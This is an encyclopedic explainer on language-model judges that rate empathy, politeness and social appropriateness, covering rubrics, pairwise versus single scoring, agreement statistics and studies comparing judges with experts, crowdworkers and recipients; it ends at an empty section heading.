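# Language-model judges as raters of empathy, politeness and social appropriateness

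## What does a language model do when it rates empathy or politeness?

A language-model judge is a language model that someone has prompted to score or compare pieces of text in place of a human rater. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to continue a text by training on very large collections of writing, so a model given an essay followed by the word "Grade" may continue it with a grade. Researchers began using judges in earnest around 2023, at first to decide which of two chatbots had given the more helpful answer. They now also use them to rate how empathetic a reply to a distressed person is, how polite a request is, or whether behaviour suits its setting. Empathy, politeness and social appropriateness are soft values, meaning social or emotional qualities for which people's judgments are the only evidence.

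Model judges replaced human raters largely because human raters are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called human evaluation the gold standard but looked for a substitute to save time and money. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that one preference label cost about $0.06 from a model and $0.67 from a person. A model can also rate thousands of texts at once, which matters when every reply produced in a training run needs a score.

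Another reason to use language models to rate empathy is that good human ratings are hard to collect at scale. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* that crowdworkers, who label texts online for small payments, often disagree and tend not to read complicated guidelines. Trained experts do better, but it isn't feasible to hire enough of them to label at scale. A language-model judge receives the full guidelines with every text, though it may not apply them as an expert would.

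### One judgment, step by step

In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how models break bad news to patients. The paper is a convenient example because it prints the prompts in full. Each of the 156 prompts told a model to speak as a physician to a patient of a certain age, sex, region and education, and named the diagnosis and the outlook, such as pancreatic cancer at 50 with a five-year survival rate of about 13%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models in the spring of 2025, each wrote a short speech in answer to every prompt. The same two models then served as judges, each marking its own work as well as the other's, and GPT-4o gave itself high marks. Each conversation they judged contained only one instruction and one speech, with no reply from the patient.

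The rubric comes next. It is the written definition of a quality and its score levels. Yao and colleagues wrote one for cognitive empathy (showing that one understands another's feelings) and one for affective empathy (showing that one shares or responds warmly to them). On the affective rubric, a reply scores 1 if it has little or no emotional resonance, and 2 if it acknowledges the person's feelings but only partly shares or validates them. To score 3, it must genuinely share the person's emotional state, validate it, and convey warmth and understanding. The scale has only three levels because neighbouring levels on a longer one, such as 3 and 4 out of 5, are hard for both models and human raters to tell apart. The rubric refers to the feelings of "the speaker", but only the physician speaks in this set-up, so the judge has to work out that the patient is meant.

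The prompt contains the rubric and instructions that tell the judge to rate only affective empathy, list what to read and in what order, and limit the answer to a label followed by 1, 2 or 3, then a one-sentence reason. Yao and colleagues combined this prompt with the text to be rated and sent both to the judge. The prompt includes no sample replies with human ratings, so the judge relies on its training and three lines of rubric to decide what counts as a 2.

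The model might return a score of 2, then explain that the physician names the patient's fear but moves quickly on to treatment. A short script uses a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, to extract the digit and stores it with the reason. That reason may not explain the score, because a language model writes from left to right and a sentence written after the score cannot have helped produce it. Zheng and colleagues put the explanation first in their prompts so that it can influence the score. But Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that writing an explanation first narrows the spread of a judge's possible scores and often makes the scoring less accurate.

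The "spread" exists because the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The digit in the answer is usually the most likely one. Suppose that for one reply the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 are 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55, and for another they are 0, 0.10 and 0.90. Both replies score 3 if the researcher takes the most likely digit. If the researcher averages the digits, weighted by probability, the first reply scores 2.45 and the second 2.90. Wang and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-4o and three smaller models, using general collections of human preferences, not empathy data. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored replies singly and without an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on one of those collections from 84% to 88%.

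### Scoring one reply or choosing between two

Yao and colleagues had their judges score each reply on its own. In the other common method, pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one or calls a tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used both methods. For scoring, the judge was told to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. For comparison, it was told to choose A, B or a tie and give a confidence rating.

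Comparison picks up small differences that a coarse scale hides. Two speeches can both earn a 3 on Yao's rubric even when any reader would find one warmer. Zheng and colleagues add that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the judge model changes, so a 2.4 from one judge may not mean the same as a 2.4 from another. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies, so ten replies make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. A comparison also doesn't show how warm either reply is, since the better one may still be cold. A hospital that wants to know whether its chatbot is warm enough for patients therefore needs a score.

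The order of the answers also affects a judge's verdict. Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4 returned a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%, mostly because both favoured whichever answer came first. Both models date from 2023, and the test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. Researchers still ask in both orders, and either count a win only when the same reply wins both times or, as Wang and colleagues did, average the two results.

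### Measuring a model and training one

An evaluation reports the average of the judge's scores and leaves the model under test unchanged. In training, the score becomes a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy (the model being trained) in whatever way raises that reward. The conversion from score to reward can be as simple as a linear formula, as in one baseline from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), where OpenAI's o3-mini graded each reply on an ordered scale without a rubric.

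This use of judges grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, people first read two answers to the same query and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns from many such choices to assign each answer a number, and training then makes the policy more likely to produce answers with high numbers. The Bradley–Terry model is usually used to relate the choices to the numbers. If two answers have the numbers r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). Equal numbers give even odds, and a lead of 1 gives the first answer about a 73% chance. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, a judge replaces the people and either picks the better answer or scores answers directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats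 this as replacing the probability that a person prefers the first answer with the probability that a model does. The result depends on how closely the two probabilities agree and on what the policy learns where they differ.

### Empathy

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of empathy, and a review that Yao and colleagues cite counted 43. Still, it is common to divide empathy into a cognitive and an affective part. *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) describes the cognitive part as "I understand what you feel" and the affective part as "I feel what you feel". In Yao and colleagues' examples, a physician who tells a patient "I know you are sad and this is hard for you" shows cognitive empathy, and one who says "I feel sad for you and am here with you" shows affective empathy.

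Both definitions describe something that happens inside a person. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes emotional empathy as an automatic reaction and cognitive empathy as a controlled effort to infer another's state of mind. A judge can observe neither process, so it can rate only the empathy expressed in text. For this reason, Kumar and colleagues study "empathic communication" rather than empathy as a trait. Empathic communication means acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions so that the person feels understood. By that standard, Yao's top level requires too much, because a text can't show whether sharing is genuine, especially when a program wrote it.

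What counts as expressed empathy depends on the questions in the rubric, so an empathy score means little without it. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) introduced EPITOME, a framework for messages between peers on support forums, developed with clinical psychologists. Its raters consider whether a reply expresses warmth or concern, communicates an understanding of the other person's experience, and tries to explore that experience further. A reply that is just one good question can score well on exploration and poorly on warmth. Kumar and colleagues compared EPITOME with three other frameworks, and the four contain 21 questions in total. One framework records practical advice as a form of support, while another has raters look for unsolicited advice as a lapse.

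Perceived empathy is how understood and cared for the recipient reports feeling. In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected such reports from 109 office workers over 695 conversations with chatbots, covering both single replies and whole conversations. Their scheme does not consider whether the chatbot has anything like an inner feeling. They found that ratings were highly individual and that a single poor turn could lower a user's rating of an entire conversation. They also warn that labels from third parties can miss the user's own experience. A language-model judge is always a third party, so when some rubrics ask it how far a reply would make the person feel understood, it can only guess.

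### Politeness and face

In everyday use, politeness means good manners. Linguists more often start from *Politeness* by Brown and Levinson (1987), who studied Tamil, English and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, and argued that the same principles underlie polite speech in all societies. Their theory is based on "face", the public self-image that a person wants to claim, a concept they took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, by Dimitrova-Galaczi, explains its two sides. Positive face is the desire to be approved of by others, and negative face is the desire to be unimpeded by them. Ordinary talk often threatens one or the other. Criticizing a friend's poem threatens positive face, and asking for a loan threatens negative face. In this theory, politeness is the care a speaker takes over such threats.

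*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) lists compliments and expressions of interest as positive politeness strategies, and hedging and indirectness as negative ones. A hedged sentence like "I'm somewhat concerned that this approach might not be optimal" is careful and considerate, but it can seem cold to a colleague who was hoping for enthusiasm. A judge that only counted polite phrases would get such cases wrong.

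Dimitrova-Galaczi found no agreed definition of politeness in the literature and attributed part of the confusion to scholars mixing the everyday notion with the theoretical one. Prompt writers face the same problem, because a judge told only to rate how polite a message is will apply something like the everyday notion, or whatever mix of notions its training text contained.

### Appropriateness

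Some linguists define politeness as socially appropriate speech. Appropriateness is broader and describes how well any behaviour fits a situation. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a survey in which Americans rated every combination of 37 behaviours and 15 situations (555 scenarios) from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Reading averaged 7.89 in class, 6.43 in church and 4.45 on a downtown sidewalk, so a judge needs to know both the behaviour and the situation to predict the rating.

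Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, add that such standards are often arbitrary and change over time. They separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, which people follow and enforce but can't state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Implicit norms are therefore hard to write into a rubric.

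### Why there is no answer key

A language model grades mathematics answers more accurately when it is given the correct solution. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 with a reference solution. A message of condolence has no single correct version to use as a reference. Someone could write a reference reply, but a very different reply might comfort the bereaved person more, and only people could judge whether the reference reply was good. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) notes that without a reference, the score depends on the prompt's instructions and the judge's internal model of what a good output is.

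Human ratings replace the missing answer key in different ways for different soft values. Strimling and colleagues argue that a person who rates the appropriateness of reading in church is mainly reporting a shared norm and only partly a private taste. If so, the average of many ratings is a reasonable estimate of the norm, and may be all there is to know about it. This argument does not apply to perceived empathy. Whether a grieving man felt understood is a fact about him, and observers can all agree and still be wrong. Politeness falls between the two because it relies on a community's conventions to protect one person's face, or public self-image.

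Some prompts specify whose judgment the rating should match. Strimling and colleagues asked a model to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give a behaviour's appropriateness, rather than to give its own rating. The prompt in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) names a particular society, and a variant asks for the answers its members would have given twenty years earlier. Yao's empathy prompt, like most prompts that ask for a plain verdict, does not specify whose judgment to match.

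## Whose ratings count as right, and how is agreement measured?

A judge's score is right or wrong only by comparison with human ratings, and people often rate the same reply differently. Researchers have compared judges with trained experts, crowdworkers, the person who received the message, and the average of a whole population. A judge can match one of these closely and another poorly, so the claim that a model "agrees with humans" means little unless the reader knows which humans it was compared with and which statistic was used.

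### Experts, crowdworkers, recipients and averages

Experts are the natural standard for a quality that a profession has defined, such as whether a counselling reply is safe, because they know the definition and apply it to the text. But they are slow. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) had three people with psychiatric training rate ten replies to each of 1,000 requests for support, which took somewhere between 80 and 170 hours. They treated the ratings as a reference point, not as the truth, because experts' ratings vary too. How much they vary depends partly on training. Communication researchers usually train their raters together until agreement reaches a set minimum. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts little or no such training, so they regard the agreement they measured as a lower bound.

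The main objection to using experts' ratings as the standard is that experts apply a framework without knowing the person receiving the reply. An expert whose framework treats unsolicited advice as a lapse will mark down a reply that contains it, even if the recipient found the advice useful.

Crowdworkers are closer to ordinary readers, and a researcher can afford many of them per text. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, planned for 15 ratings of each text under each condition because an earlier simulation suggested that average judgments stabilize at about that number. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If most crowdworkers give a clumsy reply credit for good intentions, as Kumar and colleagues suspect, the average will be too generous however many people rate it. Crowdworkers can also be inattentive.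 Festor and colleagues told participants the source of the texts before they rated them, but in the first of two experiments 288 of 931 could not recall it correctly afterwards.

The recipient's rating is the obvious standard for perceived empathy, but researchers often ask someone else. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (2026) describes a review of 15 comparisons between AI and human replies, most of which favoured the AI on empathy, and notes that the comparisons often relied on proxy raters and unvalidated questionnaires. A common compromise is to have people imagine being the recipient. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked participants to imagine arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep, then to rate how comforted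 a reply made them feel.

Real recipients have drawbacks as a standard. Each message has only one, so nobody can check the rating against a second recipient's. Recipients can't rate the thousands of alternative replies that a training run produces. They may also rate generously anyone who tried to help, which Kumar and colleagues suggest as a possible reason why crowdworkers' ratings were closer to recipients' ratings than experts' were. A recipient can also feel understood by a reply that gives bad advice, so even an honest rating doesn't settle whether the reply was good for them.

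A population average makes most sense for shared norms, such as those of appropriateness, and it smooths out individual quirks. But choosing the population is difficult. An average over American adults is a poor guide to what is polite in Japan, and within the United States it mostly reflects the largest group.

### Raters from different backgrounds

The best evidence on how background affects politeness ratings comes from the POPQUORN dataset, introduced in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). Pei and Jurgens recruited 506 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, who gave 25,042 ratings of 3,718 workplace emails on a scale from 1 to 5. Some emails came from the archive of the energy company Enron, and others were versions that participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

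Pei and Jurgens then estimated how each characteristic affected the rating of the same email. Black raters scored it 0.19 points higher than Asian raters did, and White raters 0.06 higher. People with a college degree scored it about 0.15 points lower than those who had stopped at high school. Every age group above 25 scored it higher than the youngest group, by 0.08 to 0.31 points, while women scored it only 0.04 lower than men. Background therefore affects the rating, but much less than a change in wording does, since the polite rewriting raised the average from 2.8 to 3.6.

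If groups of raters differ, a judge's ratings may match some groups better than others. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023) had nine models, including GPT-4, rate the POPQUORN emails. All nine models' ratings were closer to White raters' scores than to Black or Asian raters' scores, and most were closer to women's than to men's. Naming a group in the prompt did not reliably improve the match, and it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at predicting Black raters' politeness scores.

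Part of that racial gap may come from the method. Sun and colleagues compared each model with each group's average rating, but a typical email has about five ratings from White participants and fewer than one from Black participants. An average of five ratings varies less by chance than a single rating, so any reasonable prediction will tend to be closer to it.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing ratings from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings from the same dataset. On politeness, both models' ratings were still 0.14 to 0.15 points further from Black raters' scores than from White raters' scores, but the gap for Asian raters disappeared. The models' ratings were also further from those of people who had not finished high school, by 0.34 points or more, but this is weak evidence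 because that group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings in the sample. Together, demographic characteristics explained little of the distance between the models' ratings and the raters'.

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They ran GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four datasets, including the POPQUORN emails, and found the models at most about 5% more likely to agree with one group than with another. The models favoured White raters on politeness but non-White raters on one collection of toxic comments. How much the raters disagreed with each other predicted a model's agreement with them far better than their demographics did. But Brown and colleagues combined all non-White raters into one group, which could hide a gap that affects Black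 raters but not Asian raters. The evidence suggests that models from 2024 probably agree slightly less with Black raters on politeness, but that this gap is too small to account for most of the disagreement between a judge and any one person.

### When people know that an AI wrote the reply

Human ratings also depend on what raters believe about the author. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. They showed people AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences and varied only the label. People rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when the label named a human author, mainly when the replies emphasised shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that an AI had helped the supposed human also gave lower ratings. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of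 believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that labelling medical advice as AI-written lowered its empathy ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adding a human co-author to the label didn't remove this penalty. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, treat the penalty as established by earlier work and build their experiment on it.

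Festor and colleagues found a smaller penalty for the AI label. Their participants rated relationship advice, half of it written by GPT-4 and half by people. All of the advice had been chosen because earlier readers thought it sounded human. In the first experiment, the label made no significant difference. In the second, every page repeated the label beside a small picture of a person or a robot, and the AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 out of 5 and of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. The effect on cognitive empathy did not meet their threshold for significance. The penalty seems to occur only when people notice the label, and it may be stronger when the reply concerns the rater's own life, as it did in Rubin's studies.

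The penalty for being labelled as AI doesn't always cancel out the appeal of the AI's wording. Wenger and colleagues let participants choose whether to receive a human or an AI reply, truthfully labelled. Most chose the human reply, but those who chose the AI rated their reply more highly than the others rated theirs. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which truthfully labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard.

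A judge usually sees only text. If researchers validate it against people who didn't know who wrote the replies, its scores may match those people's ratings well but still overstate how cared for users will feel when they know a chatbot is replying.

### Five ways to measure agreement

Suppose people score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and a judge scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge gets the order and spacing right but scores every reply one point too high. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the statistic. In the formulas below, hᵢ is the human score for reply i, jᵢ is the judge's score, n is the number of replies, and a bar marks an average.

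**Mean signed bias** is the average of the judge's score minus the human score:

b = (1/n) Σ(jᵢ − hᵢ)

The bias here is +1. Bias measures score inflation directly, but errors in opposite directions cancel. A judge that scored the four replies 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have a bias of zero even though it ranked them in exactly the wrong order.

**Correlation** measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

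r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(jᵢ − j̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(jᵢ − j̄)²]

In the example r is 1, the maximum. Adding a constant to all of a judge's scores doesn't change r, and neither does multiplying them all by a positive number. If people score three replies 2, 3 and 4 and a judge scores them 1, 3 and 5, r is still 1.

**The intraclass correlation (ICC)** is, roughly, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Its formulas use three quantities, with k for the number of raters, here two:

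- MSR, for replies, is k times the variance of the replies' average scores. The averages are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so MSR is 3.33.
- MSC, for raters, is n times the variance of the raters' averages. These are 2.5 for people and 3.5 for the judge, so MSC is 2.
- MSE is the variation left over once one allows for each reply's average and each rater's average. Here nothing is left, so MSE is 0.

The consistency form leaves out the difference in the raters' levels, and the absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

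ICC consistency = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1)MSE]

ICC absolute agreement = (MSR − MSE) / [MSR + (k − 1)MSE + k(MSC − MSE)/n]

For the four replies, consistency is 3.33/3.33 = 1 and absolute agreement is 3.33/(3.33 + 1), or about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both, because consistency higher than absolute agreement indicates a systematic difference in level. Consistency is stricter than a test of ordering, although people often describe it as one. In the stretched example, it falls to 0.8 even though the correlation was 1.

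**Quadratic-weighted kappa** compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance, and squares each gap so that a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap observed) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

The observed gap is always 1, so its average square is 1. The chance figure is the average squared gap when every human score is paired with every judge score, as if the judge's scores had been shuffled among the replies. Over these 16 pairings it is 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. Kappa is slightly below the absolute-agreement ICC only because there are so few replies. With hundreds of replies and two raters, the two are nearly equal.

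An ICC of 0.77 is usually labelled "good" and a kappa of 0.71 "substantial", yet the judge's exact-match accuracy is zero because it never gave a reply the same score that people did. Accuracy counts a small error the same as a large one, which makes it a poor measure for graded qualities. Kumar and colleagues found the same weakness in F1, a classification score from 0 to 100 that balances false alarms against misses. In one comparison on a seven-point question, F1 was 16.4 with all seven levels. When they split the scale into "low" and "high", it ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending on the cutoff.

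The right statistic depends on how the scores will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018) notes that consistency is enough for picking the faces rated most attractive, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Similarly, the generous judge in the example would correctly pick the best of the four replies, but a clinic using its scores to release only replies rated 4 or more would let through one that people had rated 3.

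None of these measures has a fixed score that counts as good enough, because people don't agree perfectly either. Kumar and colleagues therefore compare the kappa between a judge and the experts with the kappa among the experts. A judge's kappa of 0.5 is respectable if the experts also reach 0.5 with each other, but disappointing if they reach 0.8.

### Agreement on averages and on single replies

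Badawi and colleagues wanted to know whether judges could tell better chatbots from worse ones. Before computing the ICC, they averaged each chatbot's scores over 1,000 conversations, which left nine averages for each judge and each quality. Averaging removes the differences between individual conversations, which can account for most of the variation in scores.

An invented example shows how much averaging can raise the ICC. Suppose the chatbots' true quality has a variance of 0.1, and each rater's score for a single reply adds independent noise with a variance of 1. For single replies, the ICC is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, which is close to no agreement. Averaging over 1,000 conversations cuts the noise variance to 0.001 and raises the ICC to 0.1/0.101, or about 0.99, even though the raters are no better at judging any one reply.

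A judge can agree closely with humans on chatbots' average scores and still disagree on individual replies. Badawi and colleagues print ratings for one sample conversation, in which a user describes constant worry and self-consciousness about weight. For empathy, the human rating was 3 for six of the nine chatbots' replies, 4 for two and 5 for one. GPT-4o, as judge, gave all nine a 5. The three replies with human ratings above 3 included Qwen-3-4B's, although that chatbot had the lowest average human rating for empathy across all 1,000 conversations. A single case can't establish how often such disagreement occurs, but the high ICCs for chatbot averages don't rule it out. Agreement on averages is enough for choosing which chatbot to deploy, but using a judge to reward individual replies in training requires agreement on those replies.

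### A narrow range of human scores

Because ICC is a share of the total variation, it depends on how varied the replies are as well as on how accurate the judge is. If the error variance is 0.25 and the replies' true scores have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25, or 0.8. If the replies are nearly all alike, with a variance of 0.1, the same error gives 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* points out that researchers can likewise raise the ICC of a brain measurement by recruiting people from a wider range of ages.

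A shortage of unsafe replies, more than poor judging, may explain one of Badawi and colleagues' main findings, that judges were unreliable on safety. They suggest that the models may lack the necessary expertise. But the human averages for safety ran only from 4.46 to 4.96 across the nine chatbots, while those for guidance ran from 3.07 to 4.51. GPT-4o's consistency ICC was lower for safety (0.48) than for guidance (0.85), even though its mean squared error was also lower for safety (0.45 against 1.51).

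The small error doesn't show that the judge rates safety well, either. A program that gave every reply a 5 for safety would have been only about 0.3 points too high on average, yet it would have missed every dangerous reply. To test whether a judge can recognise unsafe advice, researchers need a sample that contains enough of it.

### What one number leaves out

If every rater gives one reply a 3, and half the raters give another reply a 1 while the other half give it a 5, both replies average 3. A judge that gives both replies a 3 matches both averages. But its score for the second reply reflects nobody's reaction and doesn't show that the reply would please some people and upset others.

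Disagreement on this scale is common for soft values. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, differences between raters accounted for 27% to 32% of the variation in scores, more than the 19% to 22% that came from differences between the texts. For politeness ratings, Pei and Jurgens found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but they argue that the systematic part, such as the differences by race and education, consists of valid views and should not be treated as error.

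Sun and colleagues note that a model gives one prediction unless someone asks it for a distribution. Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated runs of one model could not simply replace the variety of several human raters. A judge's uncertainty about which digit to write also differs from disagreement among people, since a model may assign a high probability to 3 for a reply that divides its readers.

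## How closely do judges agree with people about empathy?

Judges released in 2024 and 2025 matched communication experts well on questions about what a reply visibly does, such as whether it invites the other person to say more. They did much worse when asked to rate empathy as a whole in a single question, and they scored empathy higher than clinical raters did. Most of the evidence comes from two large comparisons. Kumar and colleagues found judges nearly as reliable as experts, while Badawi and colleagues found that judges overrated empathy and recommended close human oversight. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies disappears when their results are compared using the same statistic.

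### Three experts and 200 conversations

Kumar and colleagues released their preprint in June 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article the following February. They took 50 conversations from each of four English-language collections. The first contains short chats between crowdworkers about a sad or frightening event, and the second contains posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit. In the third, people described a personal difficulty and a stranger wrote back. In the fourth, Lend an Ear, people practised supporting a simulated partner with a problem at work. People wrote all the supportive replies in the sample, because Kumar and colleagues excluded the AI-written replies in one collection.

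Three of the article's authors served as the experts. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each collection had its own questions, 21 in total, and each expert gave 1,050 ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the same questions.

The judges' prompt gave them more help than most judges get. It opened with a long guide to empathic communication, which contrasted weak replies with better ones and advised supporters to validate feelings before solving problems and to ask before giving advice. Next came three sample conversations with scores from experts, followed by the conversation to rate, the question and an instruction to answer with a number. The samples showed the judges how experts use the scale, which Yao's bad-news prompt, for instance, did not do.

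The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts. Gemini reached the experts' median on 15 of the 21 questions, and it tended to do well on the questions where the experts agreed with each other. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) described the models as almost as good as human experts.

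The comparison slightly favors Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini with the median of all three experts' ratings, which contains less random error than one person's ratings. If the experts' errors are independent and similar in size, a fourth expert would reach a kappa of about 0.66 with that median, slightly above Gemini's 0.60.

The result also depends on the model. In a supplementary table with 21 kappas for each judge, the median is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o, against 0.57 for the experts. The values for Gemini are somewhat lower than in the main table. When the prompt asked the models to reason before answering, the median rose to 0.57 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-4o but fell to 0.48 for Gemini. "Near-expert" fairly describes Claude and Gemini, but not GPT-4o, which many researchers have used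 as a judge.

### Visible behaviour and interpretation

The medians conceal large differences between questions. The table gives weighted kappas for seven of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

| What the question asks about | Between pairs of experts | Experts and judge | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to elaborate | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Exploring the person's experience | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
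| Giving practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Communicating an understanding of the person's experience | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Empathy, as one overall question | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts and judges both find questions and advice easily because these have recognisable wording, which dismissive remarks often lack. In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". Experts considered this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. But it contains no hostile words, and one crowdworker marked it as validating the person's emotions.

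All three judges did badly on dismissal, with kappas of 0.14 or lower in the supplementary table. Kappa tends to be low when a behaviour is rare, but that can't fully explain these scores, because the experts rated the same 50 conversations and agreed with each other much better. The weakness matters because someone who uses a judge to screen replies to distressed people would particularly want it to catch the dismissive ones.

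Many evaluation prompts ask for a single empathy score, similar to the overall empathy question, which asks whether the responses showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. On that question, Gemini agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with each other. Kumar's results suggest that a judge does better when the rubric splits empathy into narrower questions about the text. But a judge can sometimes do well on questions that require interpretation. Gemini reached a kappa of 0.59 on communicating understanding, where two of the three pairs of experts fell below 0.3. Each figure is based on only 50 conversations, so a difference of 0.1 between two kappas could easily be chance.

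The 21 questions also overlap. Nine come from one framework and cover whether the reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and so on. For most of these nine, the experts' answers to the other questions predicted more than about 90% of the variation in their answers. A judge that gets one of the nine right will probably get most of them right, and the nine make up almost half of the values behind the median.

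Many papers on judges treat the experts' median rating as the correct answer and report F1. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can reverse the conclusion about which framework experts apply more reliably. One expert's average F1 against the median was 63.9 on the forum framework, EPITOME, and 32.0 on the nine-question framework, which suggests that experts are much less reliable on the second. But their average kappa was higher on the nine questions (0.60) than on EPITOME (0.46). The F1 scores differ mainly because EPITOME has three score levels and the other framework has seven, and exact matches are harder on a longer scale. F1 can also look high when one score is so common that a judge can match the median on most replies by always giving that score.

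### Crowdworkers and the people who received the replies

Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than Gemini did. The median of the 21 agreement values in the preprint's table is 0.33, although its discussion section gives 0.20 for the same comparison. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding instead.

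Part of the judge's lead over crowdworkers may come from its guide and sample scores, which the crowdworkers didn't have. But training alone doesn't seem to close the gap. The crowdworkers who rated the Reddit conversations had up to an hour of training with feedback, and they still fell well short of the experts on whether a reply explores the person's experience. They beat Gemini on one question, whether the reply expresses warmth or concern, scoring 0.70 to Gemini's 0.64.

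The order changes when the standard is what recipients reported. In the nine-question collection, the people who had described their difficulties also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, seen and cared for the reply made them feel. The median kappa with these ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers agreed more with recipients because both groups scored generously. Recipients mostly used the top three of the seven levels, and crowdworkers also gave high scores. Two groups that both score high will give similar ratings even if they notice different things in the replies.

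That explanation is plausible but untested. Weighted kappa counts a difference in level as disagreement, so the experts could agree more closely on ordering than their 0.11 suggests. The article gives no statistic that would separate the two, and no kappa between the judges and the recipients. But on these six questions, Gemini's kappa was 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts and only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowdworkers. Since Gemini rates so much like the experts, it is probably a poor guide to how the recipients said they felt.

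### Empathy scores that run too high

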